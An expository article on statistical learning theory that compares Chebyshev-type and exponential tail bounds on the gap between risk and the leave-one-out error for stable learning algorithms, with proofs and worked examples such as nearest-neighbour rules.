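# Polynomial and logarithmic dependence on the confidence parameter in generalization bounds: Chebyshev's inequality and exponential tail bounds for stable learning algorithms

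## Failure probability, leave-one-out error and stability

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples and returns a predictor, a rule that assigns a label or a number to each new case. The predictor's error on new cases depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so statisticians can't compute it exactly and instead estimate it from the same examples that trained the predictor. A generalization bound limits the gap between the estimate and the true error to at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ. The width ε depends on the number of examples, on properties of the algorithm and on δ, the failure probability (many papers call it the confidence parameter). As δ shrinks, ε grows like a power of 1/δ in some bounds and only like log(1/δ) or its square root in others. This difference is large enough to determine whether a bound is useful.

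### Risk and its two estimates

Let S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) be a training sample of n independent examples from one distribution, each consisting of features and a label. A deterministic algorithm A maps S to a predictor A(S). The algorithm is also symmetric, meaning that A(S) does not depend on the order of the examples. The loss ℓ(A(S), z), which lies between 0 and M, measures the predictor's error on an example z. In classification, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so M = 1.

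The risk is the expected loss on a fresh example Z, independent of the sample:

R(S) = E[ℓ(A(S), Z) | S].

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, study two estimates of it. The empirical error, which older papers call the resubstitution estimate, tests the predictor on its own training examples:

R_emp(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S), Zᵢ).

The leave-one-out error, or deleted estimate, tests each example on a predictor trained without it:

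R_loo(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(A(S∖i), Zᵢ),

where S∖i stands for the sample with Zᵢ removed. In general this takes n extra rounds of training. The reason to pay for them is that the empirical error can be worthless. Consider the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point. If the features have a continuous distribution, each training point is its own nearest neighbour and the empirical error is zero, whatever the risk.

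The probability in a generalization bound is over the draw of the training sample S. The risk already averages over the fresh example, and the algorithm is deterministic, so S is the only source of randomness. Suppose a thousand laboratories each collect their own n examples, train the same algorithm and apply the same bound with δ = 0.05. On average, the bound fails for at most fifty of them, and no laboratory can tell from the bound whether it has failed in its own case. The risk also varies between laboratories, because each has trained a different predictor.

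### What a small δ costs

Bounding only the variance and then applying Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound with a factor of 1/√δ. Exponential inequalities give a factor of √ln(1/δ) or, in less favourable cases, ln(1/δ). At the conventional level of δ = 0.05, the difference between these factors seems small.

| δ | 1/√δ | ln(1/δ) | √ln(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
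| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 3.7 |

The gap is even larger when measured in training examples. If the rest of the bound shrinks like 1/√n, then lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 without widening the bound requires 50,000 times as many examples under the polynomial dependence and 4.6 times as many under the square-root-logarithmic one.

Very small values of δ arise in practice because people compare models. Suppose an analyst trains k models, computes an error estimate for each and keeps the one that looks best. A bound for one model fixed in advance does not cover the selected model, because the choice depends on the data and a model may look best precisely because its estimate is too low. The standard remedy is to make all k bounds hold at once. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so it is enough for each bound to hold with failure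 probability δ/k. With δ = 0.05 and a thousand models, δ/k is 0.00005. The polynomial factor √(k/δ) is then 141, up from 4.5 for a single model, while √ln(k/δ) rises only from 1.7 to 3.1. In general, the polynomial bound widens by √k, while the exponential bound depends on k only through its logarithm. Searches over a few thousand settings of a tuning parameter are routine, and a bound that widens by √k soon exceeds M and carries no information.

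### Notions of stability

Neither kind of bound can hold for every algorithm. If deleting a single example can send the algorithm to a very different predictor, the leave-one-out error is an average over predictors that have little to do with the one in use. Some form of stability has to rule this out, and the literature contains several. All of them concern the change in loss at a fresh point Z when one training example goes missing:

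Δ = ℓ(A(S), Z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), Z).

For a symmetric algorithm the distribution of Δ is the same for every i.

| Notion | Quantity | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Error stability | absolute value of the mean, \|E Δ\| | β_err |
| Hypothesis stability (L1) | mean absolute change, E\|Δ\| | β₁ |
| Mean-square stability (L2) | mean squared change, E Δ² | β₂² |
| Lq stability coefficient | q-th moment norm, (E\|Δ\|^q)^(1/q) | β_q |
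| Uniform stability | a limit on \|Δ\| for every sample, every deleted example and every test point | β |

A small stability coefficient means a stable algorithm. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, remark that "sensitivity" would be a better word than "stability", but they keep "stability" for consistency. Celisse and Guedj (2016) introduced the Lq coefficients in *Stability revisited* to get a condition between weak first-moment stability and the more demanding uniform stability.

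For symmetric algorithms the notions form a chain. For every q ≥ 2,

β_err ≤ β₁ ≤ β₂ ≤ β_q ≤ β.

The first inequality holds because positive and negative changes can cancel in E Δ but not in E|Δ|. The middle ones hold because the q-th moment norm under a probability distribution never decreases as q grows, and the last holds because no average exceeds the maximum. The comparison uses the square root of the mean-square stability.

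Definitions of error stability differ. The version in the table averages over samples, while Bousquet and Elisseeff require |R(S) − R(S∖i)| ≤ β for every sample S. Hypothesis stability implies only the averaged version, although Bousquet and Elisseeff remark that it implies theirs. An algorithm's average change can be tiny even if its change on a few rare samples is large.

The terms of the chain can differ greatly, which is easiest to see with the 0–1 loss. There |Δ| is either 0 or 1, so |Δ|^q = |Δ| and β_q = β₁^(1/q). One example is the two-class rule that predicts by majority vote among the 25 nearest training points. For this rule, Devroye and Wagner (1979) proved in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* that deleting one example changes the label of a fresh point with probability at most 4√25/(√(2π)·n), or about 8/n. With n = 10,000, this gives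 β₁ ≤ 0.0008, β₂ ≤ 0.028 and β₁₀ ≤ 0.49, while the uniform stability is 1, the worst possible value. More generally, Kutin and Niyogi (2002) observe in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* that an algorithm that outputs only the labels ±1 and has uniform stability below 1 must return the same predictor for every training set.

Unlike the averaged coefficients, uniform stability does not depend on the distribution of the data, so it cannot reflect that an algorithm behaves well on easy problems. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári also point out that one can estimate hypothesis and mean-square stability from a finite sample, whereas computing the uniform coefficient is intractable.

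All these notions measure the change in loss at a fresh point, which suits the leave-one-out error. Analysing the empirical error requires a further condition, pointwise hypothesis stability, which limits the average of |ℓ(A(S), Zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖i), Zᵢ)|, the change at the deleted example. The nearest-neighbour rule shows that hypothesis stability does not imply pointwise hypothesis stability. Its hypothesis stability is at most 1/n, because a given training point is the nearest one to a fresh point with probability 1/n, but its pointwise coefficient equals its expected leave-one-out error, which need not be small.

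### Deleting a point and replacing it

Some authors define stability by deleting an example, and others by replacing it with an independent copy. Celisse and Guedj place Devroye and Wagner, and Bousquet and Elisseeff, in the first group, and Kutin and Niyogi in the second. The same name can therefore refer to different quantities, and constants from papers that use different definitions must be converted before they can be compared. Here β denotes stability under deletion and γ denotes stability under replacement.

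Going from deletion to replacement costs a factor of two. Write Sⁱ for the sample in which a new example has taken the place of Zᵢ. Removing the newcomer from Sⁱ leaves S∖i, exactly as removing Zᵢ from S does, so the triangle inequality gives, for every test point z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| + |ℓ(A(S∖i), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ 2β.

Uniform deletion stability β thus implies uniform replacement stability γ ≤ 2β.

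Stability under replacement does not generally imply stability under deletion. For example, an algorithm could ignore its data and always predict "yes" when n is even and "no" when n is odd. Replacing an example never changes its predictions, so γ = 0, but deleting one reverses them all. Its leave-one-out error is therefore the error of the opposite predictor to the one trained on all n examples. The example is artificial, but it shows why deletion is the natural notion for an estimate that compares training on n examples with training on n−1.

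### How the notions arose

Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, credits Mosteller and Tukey with an early and clear formulation of leave-one-out cross-validation in 1968. Ten years later Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, showed that for classifiers that decide from a fixed number of nearest training points, the mean-square difference between risk and leave-one-out error is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the distribution. In March 1979 Devroye and Wagner obtained exponential bounds for the same local rules. In September of that year Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, extended the mean-square argument to every symmetric classification rule, with a bound that depends on the average change under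 deletion. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (journal version 1999), named this idea hypothesis stability, judged it too strong for many algorithms, and introduced error stability as a weaker substitute. Both of their definitions limit the probability of a large change, whereas later authors mostly limit the average change. In 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff instead strengthened the condition to uniform stability and derived exponential bounds for a wide family of regularized methods. In 2019 Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári described a literature divided between polynomial bounds from the averaged notions and exponential bounds from the uniform one.

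### The leave-one-out error is right on average

For the mean of the leave-one-out error, the weakest of these notions is already enough. Kearns and Ron call the underlying identity well known, and the proof takes three steps. By linearity, the expectation of R_loo(S) is the average of the n terms E[ℓ(A(S∖i), Zᵢ)]. Each term has the same value, since the examples are independent and identically distributed. And because Zᵢ is independent of S∖i, it serves as a fresh test example for a predictor trained on n−1 examples. Hence, with Sₙ₋₁ for a sample of size n−1,

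E[R_loo(S)] = E[R(Sₙ₋₁)].

The leave-one-out error is an unbiased estimate of the risk at sample size n−1. The user, however, has trained on all n examples. Subtracting the mean risk at size n gives

|E[R_loo(S)] − E[R(S)]| = |E[ℓ(A(S∖i), Z)] − E[ℓ(A(S), Z)]| = β_err ≤ β₁,

so the two means differ by at most the hypothesis stability. For the 25-neighbour rule with 10,000 examples, that is less than one part in a thousand.

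The leave-one-out error can equal the risk on average and still be far from it on particular samples. Kearns and Ron give an example in which the labels are flips of a fair coin and the algorithm predicts whichever label is more common in the sample. Every predictor has risk 1/2, so the mean of the leave-one-out error is also 1/2. If the sample contains 50 heads and 50 tails, deleting a head leaves tails in the majority, so the algorithm predicts tails and gets the deleted head wrong. The same happens with every deleted tail, so the leave-one-out error is 1. On unbalanced samples it is slightly below 1/2, which offsets the balanced samples in the mean. A sample of 100 flips is perfectly balanced with probability about 0.08, and this probability falls only like 1/√n, so getting it below 0.001 takes more than 600,000 examples. How rare such samples are depends on the higher moments of the difference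 R_loo − R, and on what the algorithm's stability implies about those moments.

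## How a bound on moments becomes a bound with confidence

Let X be the error of an estimate, such as the difference R_loo − R. Its moments are averages over training samples, whereas a bound with failure probability δ concerns the share of samples on which |X| is large. Markov's inequality leads from one to the other. For any variable Y ≥ 0 and any threshold t > 0,

P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y]/t.

A nonnegative random variable Y is at least t when the event Y ≥ t occurs and at least 0 otherwise, so E[Y] ≥ t·P(Y ≥ t). Chebyshev's inequality, the Chernoff bound and the tail bounds derived from moments in recent stability papers all come from applying this inequality to different choices of Y.

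### Squares and higher powers

Take Y = X². The events |X| ≥ t and X² ≥ t² are the same, so P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ E[X²]/t². Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1−δ,

|X| ≤ √(E[X²]/δ).

This is Chebyshev's inequality, the source of the factor 1/√δ. Textbooks usually state it for the distance of X from its mean, with the variance σ² in place of E[X²]. The distinction matters for an error estimate because E[X²] is the variance plus the square of the mean, and the mean of R_loo − R need not be zero, so Bousquet and Elisseeff work with the second moment.

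Nothing restricts the argument to squares. Write ‖X‖_p = (E|X|^p)^(1/p) for the p-th moment norm. Taking Y = |X|^p gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

|X| ≤ ‖X‖_p · δ^(−1/p).

At δ = 0.000001, the factor δ^(−1/p) is 1,000 for p = 2, 32 for p = 4 and 4 for p = 10. But ‖X‖_p grows with p, and for some variables it is infinite beyond a certain p. If only finitely many moments are available, the bound is still a power of 1/δ, though a smaller one.

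### Exponential moments and Hoeffding's inequality

Now take Y = exp(λX) for some λ > 0. Markov's inequality gives

P(X ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) · E[exp(λX)].

This holds for every λ > 0, so one can pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is the Chernoff bound. Suppose X has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with scale s, meaning that E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every real λ. The exponent −λt + λ²s²/2 is smallest at λ = t/s², where it equals −t²/(2s²). The same argument for −X covers the other tail, and adding the two probabilities gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

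|X| ≤ s·√(2 ln(2/δ)).

Every variable Y with values in an interval [a, b] is sub-Gaussian around its mean, with s = (b−a)/2. To prove this, let L(λ) be the logarithm of E[exp(λ(Y − E[Y]))]. Both L and its first derivative vanish at λ = 0. The second derivative at λ equals the variance of Y under a new distribution that reweights outcomes in proportion to exp(λY). Y still lies in [a, b] under that distribution, so its variance is at most (b−a)²/4. Integrating twice gives L(λ) ≤ λ²(b−a)²/8.

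For a sum of independent variables, the exponential of the sum is a product of independent factors, so its expectation is the product of their expectations and the values of s² add up. The mean Ȳ of n independent values in [0,1], with expectation μ, thus has s² = 1/(4n), and

P(|Ȳ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality. The general version, in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, allows each value to have its own range. The proof uses independence only to split the expectation of the product into a product of expectations, and it fails without that step.

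### The growth of the moments decides the form of the bound

One can also get a logarithm from ordinary moments, provided that all of them are under control. Suppose that for some constants a and b,

‖X‖_p ≤ a√p + bp for every p ≥ 2.

For δ below e^(−2), or about 0.135, choose p = ln(1/δ). Then δ^(−1/p) = e, whatever the value of δ, and the moment version of Markov's inequality gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

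|X| ≤ e·(a√ln(1/δ) + b·ln(1/δ)).

Moments that grow like √p give a bound that grows like √ln(1/δ), and moments that grow like p give one that grows like ln(1/δ). In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) use p = ln(e/δ), which is slightly larger than ln(1/δ) and covers every δ if the moment condition holds from p = 1. They also state the converse that if |X| ≤ a√ln(e/δ) + b·ln(e/δ) with probability at least 1−δ, for every δ, then ‖X‖_p ≤ 3a√p + 9bp. Converting between tail bounds and moment bounds therefore changes them only by constant factors.

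The choice of p is easiest to follow for a standard normal variable, whose moments have exact formulas. At δ = 0.000001:

| p | ‖X‖_p | δ^(−1/p) | Bound on \|X\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| 6 | 1.57 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.9 |
| 14 | 2.33 | 2.68 | 6.2 |
| 28 | 3.25 | 1.64 | 5.3 |

The exact threshold is 4.9, and the Chernoff bound gives 5.4. Chebyshev's inequality, in the first row, gives a bound about 200 times the exact threshold, even though the variable has very light tails. The rule p = ln(1/δ) gives p = 14, which is close to the best value. By p = 100, the bound has risen again to 7.0.

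That the best moment bound beats the Chernoff bound here is no accident. Fix t, and let m be the smallest value of E|X|^k/t^k over the whole numbers k = 0, 1, 2, …. Expanding the exponential as a power series gives

E[exp(λ|X|)] = Σₖ λ^k·E|X|^k/k! ≥ m·Σₖ (λt)^k/k! = m·exp(λt),

so m ≤ exp(−λt)·E[exp(λ|X|)] for every λ > 0. The same series explains the two rates of growth. If the moment norms grow like √p, it converges for every λ. If they grow like p, the factor k! in the denominator only just keeps up with E|X|^k, and convergence is certain only for small λ. The optimal λ of the sub-Gaussian calculation may then lie out of reach, and large deviations cost ln(1/δ) instead of its square root.

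Moments are often easier to handle than exponentials because ‖·‖_p obeys the triangle inequality, so a proof can split X into pieces and bound each one separately. For example, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that, for an algorithm with uniform replacement stability γ, the difference between risk and empirical error has a p-th moment norm of at most 33pγ + M√(2p/n) for every p ≥ 2. With p of order ln(1/δ), this becomes a bound of order γ·ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

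The moment-growth rule is convenient, but its bound is looser by a constant factor. For a mean of n independent values in [0,1], a lemma in the same paper bounds the moment norm by √(p/(2n)). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.000001, the rule turns this into a deviation bound of 0.071, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.027.

### The variance alone gives nothing better than 1/√δ

The factor 1/√δ is an artifact of the proof for the normal variable, but some other variables with the same variance attain it. For any fixed σ and δ, let X equal σ/√δ with probability δ/2, −σ/√δ with probability δ/2, and 0 otherwise. Then X has mean zero and variance δ·(σ²/δ) = σ², and |X| reaches σ/√δ with probability exactly δ, so Chebyshev's inequality holds with equality.

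No smaller threshold works for every variable with variance σ². If t < σ/√δ, we can pick δ′ slightly above δ so that t < σ/√δ′. The three-point variable for δ′ then exceeds t with probability δ′ > δ. A bound that uses only the mean and the variance must hold for such variables, so its dependence on δ can't be better than 1/√δ.

Bounding |X| as well changes little. If |X| never exceeds M, the three-point variable is still allowed as long as σ/√δ ≤ M. With σ = 0.005 and M = 1, this condition holds for every δ down to 0.000025. So the fact that R_loo − R always lies between −M and M does not by itself give a bound that depends logarithmically on δ.

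The example uses a different variable for each δ. A single variable with finite variance cannot attain Chebyshev's limit at every δ, since t²·P(|X| > t) must tend to zero as t grows. But a variable with a tail proportional to 1/(t² ln² t) comes close, since its variance is finite and its thresholds grow like 1/√δ up to a logarithmic factor.

Averaging independent values does not remove the problem either if only their variance is known. Let each of n values equal ±σ√(n/δ) with total probability δ/n, and 0 otherwise, so that each has variance σ². With probability close to δ, exactly one of them is nonzero, and the mean then has absolute value σ/√(nδ), which is Chebyshev's threshold for a mean. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved a lower bound of this kind for every δ up to 1/e. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, this lower bound is within 0.2 per cent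 of Chebyshev's upper bound.

This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which says that the sample mean of any distribution with finite variance has a normal shape in the limit. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, point out that the theorem is only asymptotic. It applies to one fixed distribution as n grows, whereas the worst distribution for Chebyshev's inequality changes with n and δ.

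Catoni also bounds the deviation of the empirical mean when the kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance, is at most κ. The mean then behaves much like a normal variable until δ falls to about 1/n. For much smaller δ, the worst-case deviation is about σ·(κ/(n³δ))^(1/4), which contains the factor δ^(−1/p) with p = 4. A nearly matching lower bound shows that this power of 1/δ is also unavoidable.

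The sample mean satisfies a sub-Gaussian bound at every δ if the moment norms of the individual values grow no faster than √p. No estimator of the mean can do much better. Lugosi and Mendelson give a theorem that, for n > 5 and δ between 2e^(−n/4) and 1/2, every estimator has some distribution with variance σ² for which its error exceeds σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. Some estimators other than the sample mean, such as median-of-means, achieve an error of this order for every distribution with finite variance.

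### Ten thousand independent values

The table uses the mean of 10,000 independent values in [0,1], such as the 0–1 losses of a fixed classifier on 10,000 test examples. Each value has variance at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the mean is at most 0.005. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the deviation of the mean by 0.005/√δ, and two-sided Hoeffding bounds it by √(ln(2/δ)/20,000). The last two columns show how many values each inequality requires for a deviation of at most 0.01.

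| δ | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Values needed, Chebyshev | Values needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.158 | 0.019 | 2.5 million | 38,000 |
| 0.000001 | 5 | 0.027 | 2.5 billion | 73,000 |

A bound of 5 on the deviation is useless for a mean that lies between 0 and 1. The bound becomes vacuous once δ drops below 0.000025. In general, to guarantee a deviation of at most ε, Chebyshev's inequality requires 1/(4ε²δ) values and Hoeffding's requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). The two requirements differ only in how they depend on δ.

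The three-point construction cannot occur here, because at δ = 0.001 it would need individual values about 1,600 away from zero, and these values never exceed 1. This bound on each independent value rules out the polynomial tail, which a bound on the mean alone would not do.

Chebyshev's inequality can still give a tighter bound than Hoeffding's when the variance is small and δ is moderate, because Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the losses but not their variance. For a classifier with an error rate of 0.001, the variance of each loss is about 0.001. At δ = 0.05, Chebyshev's inequality then gives a bound of 0.0014, a tenth of Hoeffding's 0.014. Hoeffding's bound is tighter once δ falls below about 0.0002, and at δ = 0.000001 Chebyshev's bound is 0.32.

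### Why a trained predictor needs another argument

These calculations apply to a classifier chosen before the test examples arrive, but the n losses in the leave-one-out error are not independent. The predictor tested on Z₁ was trained on Z₂ and vice versa, and the two share their other n−2 training examples. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári warn that the resulting correlations can be strong and may raise the variance of the leave-one-out error well above that of the empirical error.

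Even weak correlations add up, since n losses form n(n−1)/2 pairs. If each loss has variance v and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v/n + (1 − 1/n)·ρv.

With ρ = 0.01, an average of 10,000 losses is only as precise as an average of 99 independent ones, and more data would hardly help unless ρ also shrinks.

The majority rule on fair coin flips has a leave-one-out error of 1 on every balanced sample. On an unbalanced sample of even size n, the error equals the share of the rarer label. If q is the probability of a balanced sample, the variance of the leave-one-out error is exactly q/4 + 1/(4n), whereas independent losses would give only 1/(4n). For n = 10,000, the variance is 0.0020, about eighty times the 0.000025 for independent losses. The variance falls like 1/√n because q does, so using Hoeffding's inequality as if the losses were independent would give a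 false bound.

A variance or moment bound for a trained predictor must therefore come from how the algorithm responds to changes in its data, and for the variance the general tool is the Efron–Stein inequality. Let F(S) be any function of n independent examples with finite variance, and let Sⁱ be the sample with an independent copy in place of Zᵢ. Then

Var F(S) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(F(S) − F(Sⁱ))²].

Boucheron, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Moment inequalities for functions of independent random variables*, credit the inequality to Efron and Stein, with an improvement by Steele, and note that it becomes an equality when F is a sum. For example, if F is the mean of n values with variance v, each replacement changes F by (Zᵢ − Zᵢ′)/n. The expected square of this change is 2v/n², so the right-hand side is v/n, the variance of F.

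The proof works by conditioning on the examples one at a time. Let Dᵢ be the change in the conditional expectation of F(S) when Zᵢ becomes known. The differences Dᵢ add up to F(S) − E[F(S)] and are uncorrelated, so the variance of F(S) is the sum of the E[Dᵢ²]. Each Dᵢ is a conditional average of F(S) − EᵢF(S), where Eᵢ averages over Zᵢ alone and holds the other examples fixed. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so E[Dᵢ²] ≤ E[(F(S) − EᵢF(S))²]. The right-hand side is half the expected squared difference between F(S) and F(Sⁱ). The argument requires independent examples, but F can combine them in any way, including by training a predictor on them.

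Stability lets us bound the differences F(S) − F(Sⁱ), for example when F is the risk R(S). As with uniform stability, replacing a training point instead of deleting it doubles the bound, so the root mean square change in the loss at a fresh point is at most 2β₂. The same bound holds for the change in risk. The Efron–Stein inequality then gives Var R(S) ≤ 2nβ₂². If β₂ is of order 1/n, the standard deviation of the risk across training samples is at most of order 1/√n.

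A variance bound of this kind gives only a 1/√δ dependence. A logarithmic dependence requires bounding the higher moments too, and Boucheron and colleagues extend the inequality to them. They sum the squared decreases in F when each example is replaced in turn, and average this sum over the replacements. If the result never exceeds a constant c, the p-th moment norm of the upward deviations of F grows no faster than √(pc), and the moment-growth rule then gives a √ln(1/δ) dependence. McDiarmid's inequality and the exponential Efron–Stein inequality use exponential moments instead.

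The polynomial bound on the leave-one-out error comes from bounding E[(R_loo − R)²]. One could bound the variance of R_loo − R with the Efron–Stein inequality and add the squared mean, which is at most β_err². Bousquet and Elisseeff instead expand the square directly, because this gives better constants.

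## The Chebyshev bound for the leave-one-out error

The polynomial bound assumes nothing about the algorithm's stability beyond the average change β₁. For every symmetric algorithm with losses between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that

E[(R − R_loo)²] ≤ M²/(2n) + 3Mβ₁.

Chebyshev's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

|R − R_loo| ≤ √((M² + 6Mnβ₁)/(2nδ)).

The proof extends the mean-square argument of Rogers, Wagner and Devroye from classification to any bounded loss.

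### Expanding the square

Write Lᵢ = ℓ(A(S∖i), Zᵢ) for the loss on the i-th example when the algorithm trains without it, so that R_loo is the average of L₁, …, Lₙ. The expected square has three parts:

E[(R − R_loo)²] = E[R²] − 2E[R·R_loo] + E[R_loo²].

The risk is an average over a fresh example, so its square is an average over two independent fresh examples Z and Z′, and E[R²] = E[ℓ(A(S), Z)·ℓ(A(S), Z′)]. In the second part all n examples contribute equally, by symmetry, which gives E[R·R_loo] = E[ℓ(A(S), Z)·L₁]. The third part contains n diagonal products Lᵢ² and n(n−1) cross products LᵢLⱼ, so

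E[R_loo²] = (1/n)·E[L₁²] + (1 − 1/n)·E[L₁L₂].

No loss exceeds M, so L₁² ≤ M·L₁. Grouping everything that carries a factor 1/n gives

E[(R − R_loo)²] ≤ (1/n)·E[L₁(M − L₂)] + C,

where C = E[ℓ(A(S), Z)·ℓ(A(S), Z′)] − 2E[ℓ(A(S), Z)·L₁] + E[L₁L₂].

The first term is sampling noise, which remains even if the algorithm returns the same predictor for every sample. L₁ and L₂ both have mean m but are not independent, so we use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the square of the expectation in this term by E[L₁²]·E[(M − L₂)²] ≤ M²·m(M − m) ≤ M⁴/4. The expectation is therefore at most M²/2, and the noise term is at most M²/(2n). If L₁ and L₂ were independent, the expectation would be m(M − m) ≤ M²/4, and the bound on the noise term would be half as large.

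### Bounding the cross terms

The three expectations in C have weights 1, −2 and 1. If deleting an example never changed a prediction, all three would equal E[R²] and C would be zero. In general they differ, because some examples serve for both training and testing.

Let T be the sample without Z₁ and Z₂. Write L(Z₁Z₂; Z) for the loss at Z after training on T together with Z₁ and Z₂, L(Z₂; Z₁) for the loss at Z₁ after training on T and Z₂, and so on. Then

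C = E[L(Z₁Z₂; Z)·L(Z₁Z₂; Z′)] − 2E[L(Z₁Z₂; Z)·L(Z₂; Z₁)] + E[L(Z₂; Z₁)·L(Z₁; Z₂)].

The four examples Z₁, Z₂, Z and Z′ are independent and identically distributed, so swapping them inside an expectation does not change its value. We can therefore write C as the expected sum of three products, one for each row of the table.

| Effect of one deletion | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| L(Z₁Z₂; Z) − L(Z₂; Z) | L(Z₁Z₂; Z′) − L(Z₁Z; Z₂) |
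| L(Z₂; Z) − L(Z₂Z′; Z) | L(Z₁Z₂; Z′) − L(Z₂Z; Z′) |
| L(Z₁Z₂; Z′) − L(Z₂; Z′) | L(Z₂Z′; Z) − L(Z′; Z₂) |

Multiplying out the rows gives twelve products. Eight of them cancel in pairs after renaming, and the other four make up C.

Each entry on the left compares a predictor trained on n examples with one trained on n−1 of them, at a point in neither training set, and its expected absolute value is at most β₁. Each entry on the right is a difference between two losses, so it lies between −M and M. Therefore C ≤ 3Mβ₁, which completes the proof. Bousquet and Elisseeff write out this algebra for the empirical error and obtain the leave-one-out version by removing the tested example from every training set.

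### Checking the constants

Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) restate the bound with the same constants in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*. For the 0–1 loss, the second moment is at most 1/(2n) + 3β₁, which matches the form in which Kearns and Ron quote Devroye and Wagner's 1979 theorem. The 2002 proof mistakenly cites a neighbouring inequality that involves replacement as well as deletion, which would give 6Mβ₁ instead of 3Mβ₁. The published constant is still correct because it follows from the deletion inequality.

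Both papers state the theorem as an upper bound on the risk. Since the proof bounds the squared difference between the risk and the leave-one-out error, it also gives a lower bound with the same deviation, and both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Dropping the symmetry assumption changes the constants in the bound but not its form. Elisseeff and colleagues drop it because they study randomized algorithms, such as neural networks with random initial weights. Once the random choices are fixed, the output of such an algorithm may depend on the order of the examples. Their bound on the second moment is 2M²/n + 12Mβ₁, four times the bound for symmetric algorithms, so the bound on the deviation doubles. The failure probability then covers both the draw of the sample and the algorithm's random choices.

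### Where the proof loses information

β₁ is the same whether the loss changes by 0.001 on every sample or by 1 on only one sample in a thousand. The proof covers both cases by bounding the right-hand factor in each row of the table by M. Because the loss is bounded, a bound on the first moment of its change is enough to bound the second moment of R − R_loo.

This step loses little in the worst case. An example is the majority rule on n fair coin flips, with n even and ties broken in favour of heads. Deleting an example changes the prediction only if the sample is balanced, which has probability q, and then only for half of the examples, so β₁ = q/2. The risk is always 1/2, so the expected square of R − R_loo is the variance found earlier, q/4 + 1/(4n). The general bound gives 3q/2 + 1/(2n), which is at most six times as much. Therefore, no argument that uses only β₁ and M can improve the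 term 3Mβ₁ by more than a factor of six.

The proof cannot distinguish this rule from a better-behaved one with the same β₁. It controls higher moments only through the limit |R − R_loo| ≤ M, which does not by itself remove the factor 1/√δ, as the three-point variable showed. Determining whether that factor reflects the behaviour of real algorithms requires lower bounds on the tail.

### Nearest neighbours with ten thousand examples

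For the k-nearest-neighbour classifier with 0–1 loss, Devroye and Wagner's estimate is β₁ ≤ (4/n)·√(k/(2π)). The bound is of order √k/n because a given training example is among the k nearest to a fresh point with probability k/n, and the vote is close enough for one example to decide it with probability at most of order 1/√k.

With k = 5 and n = 10,000, nβ₁ is at most 3.57. The bound becomes √(22.4/(20,000·δ)), which is 0.150 at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.001 it is 1.06, which is vacuous. The table shows the same calculation for other values of k, using the smaller estimate β₁ ≤ 1/n for k = 1.

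| k | Bound on nβ₁ | Deviation at δ = 0.05 | Deviation at δ = 0.001 | Bound reaches 1 at δ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.084 | 0.59 | 0.00035 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 0.150 | 1.06 | 0.0011 |
| 25 | 7.98 | 0.221 | 1.56 | 0.0024 |
| 101 | 16.0 | 0.312 | 2.20 | 0.0049 |

For k = 5, the stability term makes up 96 per cent of the bound on the second moment. Chebyshev's inequality for 10,000 independent test examples gives a deviation of 0.022 at δ = 0.05, about a seventh of the leave-one-out value. The leave-one-out bound therefore needs about 45 times as many examples as independent testing for the same guarantee. For a deviation of 0.05 at δ = 0.001, it would need about 4.5 million examples.

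Judging by the table, a small k seems preferable. Bousquet and Elisseeff find this counterintuitive, since a vote among many neighbours should be more robust to noise than a vote among few. They note that sharper, exponential bounds exist for these rules, but still expect polynomial bounds to give hints about which features of an algorithm make it generalize.

### Why the empirical error needs another condition

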